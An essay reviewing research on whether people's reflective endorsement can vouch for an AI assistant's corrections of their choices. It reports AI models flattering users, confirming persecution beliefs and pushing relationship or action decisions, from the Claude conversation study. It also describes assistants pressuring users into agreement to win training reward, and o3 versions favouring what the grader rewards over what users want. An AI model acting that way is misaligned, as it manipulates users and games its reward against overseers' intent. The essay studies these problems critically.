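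Ten of the 41 participants reported no swaps during the experiment but later identified an average of 6.7 of their 8 swaps. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. Eye-tracking also suggested that participants noticed more swaps than they reported. Their pupils widened, a common sign of surprise, even after swaps they did not report at the time.

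In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces, as in most earlier studies. They reported 60 percent of the swaps at once and 72 percent in total. Their pupils also widened after swaps they never reported, though pupils can react to things a person isn't aware of.

These results make Johansson and colleagues' 13 percent a poor estimate of how often people recognise the wrong outcome, but they don't explain away the whole effect. Johansson and colleagues also questioned people afterwards and still found few who had suspected anything. Their participants saw a convincing card trick, while Grassi and colleagues' participants had five seconds to look at each wrong picture before speaking. Grassi and colleagues also didn't test moral opinions.

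For an assistant that collects verdicts, silent detection is almost as bad as blindness. If a user notices that the assistant has misdescribed her choice, but assumes that this is how the software works and politely gives a reason anyway, she has endorsed something she does not believe. The transcript looks the same as if she had noticed nothing. Silent detection is easier to fix, though. Grassi and colleagues got most of the missing reports by asking people what they had noticed.

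### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Asking people for reasons can change their choice as well as produce false explanations of it. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues asked 43 students to look at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and the other three were humorous. About half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then picked a poster to keep, with nobody watching.

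Of the 21 students who had not analysed their reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About 25 days later, a caller asked the students whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied, averaging 0.26 standard units below zero on the combined scale, compared with 0.26 above zero for the others.

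When they chose, however, they liked their posters at least as much as the other students liked theirs. An assistant that asked for their verdict then would have recorded that they were satisfied.

Wilson and colleagues' explanation is that people who analyse their reasons focus on those that are easiest to put into words. Someone who enjoys a Monet may find that the easiest thing to say about it is that a haystack is a dull subject. She then adopts the opinion that her reasons imply. Weeks later, with the poster she chose on her wall, she sees pictures in her usual way again and regrets her choice. In an earlier experiment on political attitudes, people who knew little about politics changed their views after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people did not.

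The experiment was small, and choosing different posters may not fully explain the lower satisfaction. Students who listed reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than those who took one without listing reasons, although the difference between such small groups could be chance. Taste in posters is a favourable case for the theory, because there is no right answer that reasons could help people find. Asking someone why her estimate of the number of daily births might be wrong is less risky, since better reasons should bring her closer to the truth.

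The ticket holder's case is closer to the posters. She can easily say that the ticket cost $100. She may find it harder to tell a piece of software that she has felt cut off from other people since the winter, and that this is her favourite band. If she mentioned the wasted money only because it was the easiest reason to give, there may be no sunk-cost error to correct. If the assistant then asks her to justify herself, she may talk herself into a decision that fits the reasons she could find.

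### Is reflection a better judge?

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has argued for years that philosophers expect too much of reflection. In *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, he calls reflecting on one's beliefs "a mixed bag", because it sometimes improves them, sometimes makes them worse and sometimes changes nothing. He accuses his opponents of believing in "second-order magic", the idea that thoughts about one's own thoughts are free of the faults of ordinary thoughts. He argues that when people look inward to find out why they believe something, they often make up an answer without knowing it. Evidence such as choice blindness and the poster experiment supports him.

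Kornblith also has an argument that doesn't depend on experiments. Suppose we can't rely on a person's judgment until she has reflected on it, because it might be mistaken. Reflection gives her a second judgment, about the first, which might also be mistaken. She would then have to reflect on that one, and so on without end. If we can trust the second judgment without another check, we need to explain why we couldn't trust the first. Korsgaard's lawyer, who could question each of her grounds in turn, had a version of this problem.

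Declan Smithies replies in *Reflection On* (2016) by sketching a role for reflection in an account of what justifies beliefs. A defender can escape the regress by requiring only that a judgment would survive reflection, so nobody has to complete an endless series of reflections. The endorsement test can be similarly modest. It calls for a second look at a judgment that somebody has already given a reason to doubt, and it need not depend on second looks always being better.

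Kornblith also uses "reflection" in a narrow sense, for thinking about one's own mental states from the inside. Much of the thinking an assistant prompts is instead about the world and the person's options, as when the ticket holder checks the refund policy or imagines having found the ticket in the street. His criticism applies most to the question "Why do you want to go?" and least to "The money is gone either way; does that change anything?"

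A further reply is that the test relies on her verdict partly because the evening is hers. An assistant that needs permission to cancel her taxi has to get it from her, even if a panel of psychologists could judge her motives more accurately. Her verdict, like a vote, can have authority without being especially reliable. But this reply depends on who led the reflection, because her verdict loses that authority if the assistant seeking her permission also steered her towards giving it.

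### An AI as the guide

Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa, in *Effective but untrustworthy*, show how strongly an AI's opinion can move a simple judgment. They start with a model in which a person combines her own estimate with the AI's and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. If her estimates average *m* with a standard deviation of *s*, and the AI's average *a* with a standard deviation of *t*, her final estimate is

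(*m*/*s*² + *a*/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²).

In this model, the best adviser for a biased person is one with the opposite bias. When *s* and *t* are equal, she ends up halfway between her own answer and the AI's. If the truth is 50 and she tends to say 60, an accurate AI brings her to 55, while an AI that says 40 brings her to 50.

The researchers then tested 512 people in Japan on images of dark and light tiles, which stood for a patient's cells. If more than half the area was dark, the patient had the disease. Participants judged the same 82 images first alone, then with verdicts from a fictional AI, then alone again. The AI's threshold for calling an image positive varied between groups. Most participants tended to see too much dark, so their own threshold for answering "positive" was a little below the correct 50 percent.

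| AI's threshold for "positive" | Participants' threshold with that AI | Correct answers on hard images |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark (shares their bias strongly) | 44.3% | 51.3% |
| 45% dark (shares their bias) | 46.2% | 61.5% |
| 50% dark (accurate) | 48.0% | 75.7% |
| 55% dark (opposes their bias) | 49.4% | 73.8% |
| 60% dark (opposes their bias strongly) | 49.2% | 70.2% |

The AIs with the opposite bias removed most of the participants' bias, but the accurate AI still led to the most correct answers. The clearest effect was that participants' accuracy on hard images fell from about 65 to 51 percent, little better than chance, with the AI that most strongly shared their bias.

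Participants also rated their trust in the AI, and tended to trust it more when its bias matched their own (correlations between 0.41 and 0.51 in size). A person's trust in an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence that it advised her well, and may partly reflect that it repeats her own mistakes.

Assistants should not secretly skew their answers to offset a user's bias. An AI that says 40 when its best estimate is 50 is deceiving the user for her own good, which is the paternalism that Kazeev and Phan want to forbid. It could instead give its best estimate and add that people tend to overestimate in this task.

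Commercial assistants face more pressure in the opposite direction, towards sycophancy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on the subject. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people with real personal conflicts became less willing to repair the relationship after talking to a sycophantic AI. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people readily follow an AI's personal advice but that it does not improve their well-being. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) showed that people who write with an opinionated language model express opinions closer to the model's. Such a shift can happen without any argument that the writer could examine and reject.

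An assistant that flatters the ticket holder might pass the endorsement test. It would tell her that going to the concert is brave, ask whether she agrees, and record a yes. An assistant that tried to talk her out of going could also get a yes if she mainly wants to be agreeable.

### One and a half million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers or her actions don't fit her values. They could rarely observe any of these directly, so they mostly measured the potential for them. They filtered out purely technical conversations, such as coding help, and had another Claude model rate each of the rest on a scale from none to severe.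 They checked the ratings against human labels and used a tool that let them study patterns without reading individual chats.

According to Anthropic, whose researchers led the study, severe disempowerment potential was rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 9.5 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed disempowerment potential, while almost none about software development did.

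In severe cases involving beliefs, Claude endorsed users' theories about being watched or persecuted with words such as "CONFIRMED". In cases involving values, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, without asking what the users wanted from the relationship. In cases involving actions, it wrote complete messages to lovers or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged.

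Users mostly asked for the assistant's judgment, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom challenged the answer. Such a user has in effect asked the assistant for the verdict that the test expects her to reach herself. If she then agrees with the assistant, her agreement adds little independent evidence.

Sharma and colleagues studied how people felt about these exchanges using a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

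The pattern changed in conversations with signs that a distortion had actually happened. Ratings fell well below average when users appeared to have adopted the AI's value judgments or acted on its advice against their own values, but stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

The main sample contained similar cases. In about 50, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". In about 50 others, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or similar falsehoods. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most kept their beliefs.

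Anthropic describes the lower ratings as a reversal, but the researchers compared different conversations rather than tracking whether individual users changed their minds. The definitions also explain part of the contrast. Sharma and colleagues note that the signs of distorted actions often include expressions of regret, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. Similarly, one sign of an adopted false belief is a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which already expresses approval. The comparison also misses users who regretted a message but never came back to complain.

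The figures therefore can't show how often people come to regret AI advice. They do show that approval and harm can occur together, and that the false beliefs are the harder case for the endorsement test. The sender of a bad message often sees its consequences, such as an angry reply or a blocked number, but someone with a false belief may never find out that it's false. A deceived user's approval doesn't count as reflective endorsement, but she will say yes as sincerely as an informed user, so the assistant can't tell the two apart by asking how sure they are.

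A thumbs up also falls well short of a reflective verdict, because a user can give one in a second without thinking about reasons. Companies collect it because it is so easy to give, and a developer who wanted to measure endorsement easily might well end up using a similar button.

### When endorsement becomes the goal

Developers who train an assistant on human feedback often reward it according to a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. A company that believed in the endorsement test might add people's verdicts on corrections to this feedback, so that the assistant earned a reward whenever a user agreed that she had made a mistake.

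Suppose that 100 users have let a sunk cost influence them, and that 50 of them would call this a mistake after hearing both sides. An assistant that presents both sides earns 50 rewards. Another gives only the economist's argument, in a tone that makes it slightly embarrassing to disagree, and earns 70. Training favours the second assistant, although 20 of its endorsements come from people who would have said no after hearing both sides. An assistant could also earn more by flagging errors mainly in users who agree easily. These might be the people who most need protection, since Sharma and colleagues found more disempowerment potential among users who were vulnerable, dependent on the AI or inclined to treat it as an authority.

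*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) gives evidence that training can push a model toward whatever its grader rewards. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded. The experiment did not involve advice or biases, but if models learn to pursue whatever is rewarded, then a model rewarded when people endorse its corrections has an incentive to get their endorsement, whether or not they made a mistake.

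Existing preference models may not share users' apparent preference for disempowering answers, but they may not screen those answers out either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly for the answers it scored highest changed the share of disempowering answers little. The program that labelled the answers was also inconsistent. A phrase like "but you know best" sometimes changed the label, so an assistant in training could learn to add that phrase to any advice.

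Developers could reward the assistant based on the verdict a person gives after living with the result, which would reduce its incentive to press for a quick yes. This would not help with users who never find out that they believe something false. A simpler precaution is to keep some measurements of endorsement out of training, so that the assistant does not learn to do well on them.

### Checks on the verdict

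Developers and outside auditors can use the following checks to test whether people's endorsements depend on something other than their own standards. Each check covers a different kind of influence.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Sham corrections:** object to choices that contain no error | People often agree that they made a mistake | Persuasion that works only when there is a plausible error |
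| **Arguments on both sides:** add the best case for the original choice | Agreement drops when people hear the other side | Pressure from the assistant's tone, or facts missing from both arguments |
| **A different guide:** repeat the reflection with another adviser | The verdict depends on who asks | Faults that both advisers share |
| **Asking again later:** put the question afresh after some weeks | The verdict does not last | False beliefs that last, and approval of whatever happened |

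Sham corrections work like the reversed rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. For example, an assistant might tell someone who sensibly compared two train fares that she should have ignored the price. The share of people who agree that they made a mistake is the control rate to subtract from the rate for real corrections. Because sham corrections are false, researchers should use them only in studies where participants have agreed to some deception and learn the truth afterwards. Researchers should also ask participants at the end what they noticed, as Grassi and colleagues did, because some will have recognized that the correction was wrong and agreed anyway.

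Arguments on both sides are easier to use in everyday advice because they require no deception, and Humphrey and Kruse's results show why they matter. The assistant should vary which side it presents first, given how much order influenced even philosophers' moral ratings. It should also argue the other side well, because a user who rejects a weak argument for going to the concert has not considered the best reasons for going.

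The different guide could be a model from another company, a friend or a printed page. A second model trained on similar ratings may flatter in a similar way, so an adviser with nothing to gain from the user's approval makes a better comparison. The user's trust is a poor basis for choosing the adviser. In Shirasuna and colleagues' experiment, people choosing an adviser by trust would often have chosen one with their own bias. Researchers can estimate how much any guide contributes by comparing the people it guided with people who reconsidered alone.

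How long to wait before asking again depends on the decision. For Wilson and colleagues' students, about three weeks with the poster on the wall was long enough for a difference to appear. The assistant should ask before it reminds the person of her earlier verdict, since Hall and colleagues' participants readily defended answers they believed they had given. Afterwards it can show her both answers and ask which she stands by. Even if her verdict lasts, she may only be approving whatever happened, as Mary did with her health plan.

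People also need time to disagree. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026) scored 134 interactive systems on how well they support reflection. Persuasive technology and systems for working with AI scored lowest, and systems that let people set their own pace scored markedly higher. Akhtar chose well-known systems, so the scores don't describe the whole field. But an assistant can easily leave a question open overnight when nothing depends on an immediate answer.

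A sincere and lasting false belief could still pass all of these checks. Suppose the assistant and a second model both rely on the same outdated page that says the venue gives no refunds. The ticket holder hears both sides, reflects for as long as she likes and gives the same verdict a month later. She never learns that she could have had her money back until noon, because only a call to the box office would have revealed this.

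## Predicting endorsement when the person cannot be asked

An assistant that manages someone's calendar, shopping and email faces dozens of choices a day, and people would stop using one that asked them to reflect on each. Most of the time it has to predict what the person would endorse on reflection, such as when a ticket holder is asleep and the taxi firm needs a confirmation.

An AI might predict what the person would say after feasible reflection, for example once she has slept, heard a fair case on each side and thought for an hour. Or it might predict her idealised endorsement, which is what she would say if she were fully informed. The two can differ because of a single fact she doesn't know. Suppose her ticket can be refunded, but only the box office knows this. However long she reflected, she would say the money is gone, while her fully informed self would tell her to phone the box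 office.

The assistant can check its predictions of what a person would endorse after feasible reflection by asking her on other days and counting how often it was right. Nobody can interview an idealised version of her, so mistakes in predicting that version's verdict may never be discovered. The idealised verdict is still attractive, because few people want others to hold them to wishes based on a mistake.

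### The fully informed adviser

Peter Railton gave one of the best-known accounts of such a verdict in *Moral Realism* (1986), which uses the example of Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist. As the blog series *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) retells it, Lonnie can drink milk or water. Water would make him feel better and milk worse, whatever he believes or wants. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning.

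Railton uses the phrase "want himself to want" because the informed self is an adviser, who considers what to want for the uninformed person in her actual circumstances. A fully informed ticket holder would already know every song and every joke between the songs, and might find the concert dull. The assistant couldn't tell from this whether the woman in bed would enjoy it.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the informed self cannot want her to want something that it would be irrational for her to want. Whether a new desire would be rational depends on how she could come to have it, so the informed self's reasonable wishes for her extend only as far as the information it could reliably convey to her. This brings the idealised verdict closer to the feasible one. The assistant may count the refund, which it could explain to her in one sentence,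 but not considerations that she could never follow.

### Can one adviser know every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is "unworkable". To compare two lives fairly, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, a guide to the debate by the writer Gwern, describes the two ways Sobel thinks an adviser might do this.

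A serial adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all. But someone who has lived in ten great cities cannot find out what life is like for a contented villager who has known nothing else. An adviser with amnesia forgets each life before starting the next, so it experiences village life as a villager would. But it judges each life by the standards it has at the time, so its judgments may conflict when its memories return.

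Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. People take in information through a particular personality, and the traits that let someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. If so, no one can appreciate all the relevant experiences from a single viewpoint.

The objection hardly matters for the concert, because the ticket holder has spent many evenings both out and at home. It is much more serious for someone deciding whether to have children or join a monastery, who might ask an AI what she would choose if she knew what her life would be like either way.

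Gwern replies that Sobel requires an adviser that never makes a mistake, a standard almost no moral theory could meet. Mark Murphy suggests that a theory which demanded less information might escape the criticism. Stephen Campbell accepts a rough ranking, since people can compare flavours of ice cream, if imperfectly, and Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could judge a life from facts about it without living it. Given these replies, the informed adviser can still serve as a rough guide, though some comparisons may have no answer. Where the informed versions of a person disagree, an assistant has no single verdict to predict.

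David Enoch asks why anyone should idealise a person's attitudes, that is, improve them before consulting them. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the watch is meant to track the time, and a flat battery makes it wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Philosophers who hold that a person's own attitudes make things good for her seem unable to appeal to accuracy in this way, so they need some other reason to idealise.

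One answer is that she needs information to react to the real option. If the ticket holder expects to hear her favourite band, but the performers are a tribute act, she is enthusiastic about a concert that isn't happening. This justifies correcting her factual beliefs, but does much less to justify replacing her with someone calmer or more consistent.

### Different procedures, different answers

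In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a form of idealisation, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act on the wishes that converge. Yudkowsky saw that extrapolation might not give one clear answer. He used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. The telephone call to the box office has almost no spread and very little distance.

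The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was once drawn to the idea that a person's idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for them, but he argues that this idea cannot supply the authority its supporters want. If a robot's goal were written in a particular place in its program, engineers could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal had stayed the same. People's values are mixed up with their beliefs and habits of thought, so there is no separate goal to check. The idealising procedure has to produce the values, so the choice of procedure determines what they are.

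Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Should his idealised self have read it? He would call it brainwashing beforehand, but afterwards he would say that it had opened his eyes. The order in which someone reads books or has experiences could also change what she ends up valuing, even if she eventually reads all the same books and has all the same experiences.

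Carlsmith finds a problem with each of several ways to pick the right procedure. The facts alone do not determine how much weight to give a simple principle over a strong intuition, or why a calm verdict should override an emotional one. The person's present views about how to reflect may conflict, and she may be wrong about them. Asking her idealised self is circular, because many procedures, including some that amount to brainwashing, would produce a person who approves of them. Choosing a procedure therefore requires a value judgment.

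The ticket holder's evening is a small example of this. One procedure might give her all the facts and a quiet hour, while another gives her the same facts and has her vividly imagine the encore. She might stay home after the first and go out after the second, and the facts are no reason to prefer either result.

The best reply is that most sensible procedures may agree on most questions. Carlsmith grants that he would be making a mistake if he spent his life eating bricks, because hardly any plausible version of himself would want to. Another reply is to idealise in small steps, letting a slightly better-informed person decide what the next improvement should be. This avoids handing control to an incomprehensible superior mind, but the first steps can still affect the final result. Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisers, and each person has to decide what authority they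 have.

An assistant could use the first reply by predicting the user's verdict under several procedures, such as an hour of quiet thought, a vivid description, or a talk with a frank friend. If the predictions agree, the choice of procedure does not matter much. If they differ, the assistant's answer depends on a choice of procedure that the user never made.

### The inner rational agent

Economists use a more modest kind of idealisation, in which they try to work out what a person would choose without some particular bias. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that the method rests on an implausible picture of the mind.

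One of the methods they criticise was designed for cases where the person cannot be asked. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about medical risks violate expected utility theory. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose fitting a model to those answers in which the patient treats a probability *p* as if it were *w*(*p*) and multiplies losses by a factor λ. The physician then keeps the patient's estimated values but sets *w*(*p*) = *p* and λ = 1, as the theory requires, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

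Suppose the survey suggests that the patient weighs a 1 percent risk of death as if it were 5 percent, and would refuse an operation for that reason. Once the formula corrects for this, the physician operates. Operating is right if she misjudged how small a 1 percent risk is. But if she understood the number and particularly dreads dying on an operating table, the correction has left out something she cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that her behaviour alone cannot show which explanation is true.

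Infante and colleagues say that such methods model a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent has complete and consistent preferences, which the shell distorts through inattention, poor memory or weak will, so removing the distortions would reveal the true preferences. But economists describe only the shell in psychological terms and take the agent's rationality for granted, though rational choice needs a psychological explanation just as much as error does.

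Some economists might identify the inner agent with "System 2", the slow, deliberate thinking that many psychologists contrast with fast, automatic judgment. Infante and colleagues answer that slow thinking probably evolved later, to support automatic thinking. There is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment. In a cafeteria, Joe chooses cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much the fruit would benefit his health. He cannot work out by logic how to weigh pleasure against health, and he shares Joe's inclination towards the more prominent food. Infante and colleagues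 see no rule of sound reasoning that he would break by acting on that inclination. If SuperReasoner's choice can depend on the display, then removing Joe's errors will not reveal which food he really prefers.

If one insists that a rational person must have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had this preference all along.

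The same difficulty arises in experiments. Students who were given a coffee mug set a median selling price of $7.12, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but that does not make either price correct. An assistant selling a user's belongings while she travels could predict both prices accurately and still not know which to act on.

Infante and colleagues accept some corrections. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and it is reasonable to call a customer's failure to pick the cheapest a mistake, because the final price is an outside standard for ranking the options.

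Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which roughly concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification. One can ask which changes would make a person's attitudes fit together without supposing that there is a flawless reasoner inside her. This removes the psychological objection, but the practical one remains because attitudes can often be made to fit in more than one way, as Savage found when he had to decide which of his two choices to change.

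### Sunstein's reply to Sugden

Sugden had summarised this argument in his 2016 paper on nudges. Sunstein replied that it is often psychologically fine to think that people have preferences which ignorance or bias stops them from satisfying. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages to help. In another, Edna thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but hasn't got round to it, and she is glad when the university enrols her automatically. Neither example depends on a hidden agent, since Luke and Edna could say what they want.

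Other people have no such prior preference. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He has it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and declines if the doctor stresses what he could lose by agreeing. Sunstein treats him like Mary with her health plan, since Thomas approves of his decision either way.

In his 2017 reply to Sunstein, Sugden agrees about Luke but says that even Thomas's approval is less settled than Sunstein assumes. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that describes the risks the other way round, and wish he had decided differently. A nudge changes the context in which Thomas judges, and a later change of context may change his judgment again.

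The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both accept that a helper can serve a goal that a person holds across different situations, and that Thomas has no clear prior preference. They disagree about how many people are like Luke, and about whether the idea of a true preference helps with the rest. An assistant can at least try to tell whether a person is like Luke or like Thomas by predicting that person's verdict under both descriptions. If the two predictions conflict, the person may have no verdict to predict, though the conflict could also come from the predicting model's sensitivity to wording.

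Sugden also doubts Sunstein's finding that 70 percent of people admit to a self-control problem, because the question began with the words "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. Sugden would prefer to count the people who use tools to restrain themselves, such as the "panic button" that locks a gambler out of an online account. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Even if every lock belonged to a different person, that would be about 6 percent of users in a year. Assistants may also find that few users leave instructions for their weak moments, in which case they will have to rely more on predictions.

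### How well language models predict individuals

In this field, a digital twin is a language model given one person's earlier answers or interviews and asked to answer new questions as that person would. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

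Other researchers could not check this result because the interviews were not public. The dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025), by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, made such checks possible. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, including personality tests and 21 tasks from behavioural economics. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), digital twins made from it score about 0.72 for accuracy, or 0.88 when divided by people's own consistency. This implies that the people themselves scored about 0.82 when they answered the same questions again.

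*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports much weaker results. Twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model given no personal information, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they represented.

A twin can have high accuracy and a low correlation at the same time. If 70 out of 100 people would endorse a correction, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 70 percent of the time but cannot identify the 30 who would object. A high accuracy score may mostly reflect answers that people share. Correlation shows whether a twin can tell people apart, and by the usual measure, the squared correlation, a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation between them. The endorsement test depends on telling people apart because it exists to protect the person who would say no.

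Digital twins do worst at imitating people's biases, which is what this test would most need them to do. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) finds them fairly good at reproducing a person's general profile when they have rich and relevant information. But on classic bias tasks, they behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks, than like people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* also lists "hyper-rationality" among five distortions, along with stereotyping and too little difference between individuals.

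*Synthetic Personalities* cites work using the Psych-201 benchmark, which found that post-training, the later stage of training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant, makes models behave less like people. Giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals on that benchmark. The assistants people use may therefore be poorly suited to predicting them, even when given a description of the user.

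A hyper-rational twin that gets someone's first answer wrong could still get her reflective one right if reflection usually brought people round to the textbook answer. But in Herweg and colleagues' experiment, about 70 percent of clear-cut violations were intentional, and a twin that always sided with the axiom would have misjudged all of those. If an assistant consulted such a twin about the ticket holder, it would probably predict that she regards honoring her sunk cost as a mistake. The twin would then be overruling her, as a software version of the inner rational agent whose existence Infante and colleagues question.

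None of these scores measures how well a twin predicts answers that people revise after hearing reasons against them. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) scores 600 predictions separately against answers from two waves of a survey, which shows whether a prediction holds up when people answer again. But the second wave doesn't test reconsideration, because it gives nobody a correction to accept or reject. The study's method is still useful for the endorsement test because it shows which of a person's earlier answers support a prediction and in which direction. A user could look at that evidence and object that it misrepresents her.

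Researchers could test predicted endorsement with existing experiments by giving a twin someone's first choices, having it predict what she did in the revision stage, and comparing the prediction with what she actually did. The twin's score would need a demanding baseline. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory data, a program that always predicted that people would keep their choices would have been right for about 50 percent of violations. A program given only the rule each person had broken, which predicted the more common response to that rule, would have been right for about 70 percent. A twin's score of 70 percent on the same data might therefore sound impressive even if the twin had learned nothing about the individual.

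### Training on simulated hindsight

Another approach is to train the assistant to give advice that people would approve of later, without modeling each user. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues propose this in *RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation.

In ordinary training on human feedback, a person rates advice soon after reading it, before she sees how it turns out. Her rating therefore depends on what she expects, which the assistant can influence. Suppose an honest assistant tells her that a concert will be a 5 out of 10, and it is. A flattering assistant leads her to expect an 8 from a concert that turns out to be a 3. The flattering assistant wins by 8 to 5 if she rates them by what she expects, but would lose by 3 to 5 if she waited until after the concerts.

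Waiting for real outcomes would slow training, and some outcomes take years, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. The assistant gives advice, and the evaluator rates it after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user acts on it. Training then rewards the assistant based on that rating.

They tested the method in simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people. Users did significantly better with assistants trained on simulated hindsight than with assistants trained on immediate feedback, and their satisfaction remained high. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another. The results suggest that developers can reduce the reward for pleasing falsehoods without making an assistant that users dislike.

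Hindsight differs from reflective endorsement. A person can regret good advice because of bad luck, which is the outcome bias that the Behavioural Insights Team measured. Luck evens out over many simulated outcomes if the simulation gets the probabilities right.

Approval after the event also does not help to choose between outcomes that a person would like equally well, so a simulated Mary's ratings would not teach the assistant which health plan to recommend. If the simulation contained the same false beliefs as the assistant, it would produce false outcomes and the assistant would learn from them, while the simulated user remained content.

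Liang and colleagues say that a single simple simulation may miss how one event leads to another when a decision involves many stages over a long period. They suggest simulations that adapt to the user and the situation as events unfold. The present method can easily handle a choice of restaurant, but probably not a choice of career.

### What people say they want

A 2023 survey bears on whether people would want an AI to act on such predictions at all. *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target* (Eric Landgrebe, Beth Barnes and Marius Hobbhahn, March 2023) asked 1,000 Americans how very capable AI systems should get their instructions. It described a personal assistant, an adviser to the government and a robot employee. For each, participants rated five ways of choosing the AI's instructions, saying both how the AI ought to work and how far they would trust it.

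*Aligned with who*, a summary of the survey, gives the overall ranking. The most popular instruction was to consider many possible outcomes and take the action the AI believes is best for society. Asking a wide range of people what they prefer roughly tied for second with doing what the AI believes its users would do "if they had a very long time to think about it", which is close to idealised endorsement. Following the users' own values came next, and following the wishes of the company that made the AI came last.

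So people on average preferred an AI that predicts their considered judgment to one that simply follows their values. Landgrebe and colleagues take the results as a sign that the public may accept AI systems that follow "reflection procedures", or processes for arriving at better values. But the most preferred instruction lets the AI decide what is best for society, regardless of what anybody would endorse. A person could like that idea and still object strongly to an assistant that cancels her taxi. The survey also described the assistant as extremely wise, smarter than the smartest people and very good at understanding emotions. Existing twins barely distinguish one person from another, so they do not fit that description.

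Respondents tended to support following the users' own values for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser, perhaps because an adviser's mistakes affect people who never chose to use it. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT, so few participants had any experience of taking advice from a capable AI, and opinions may have changed since.

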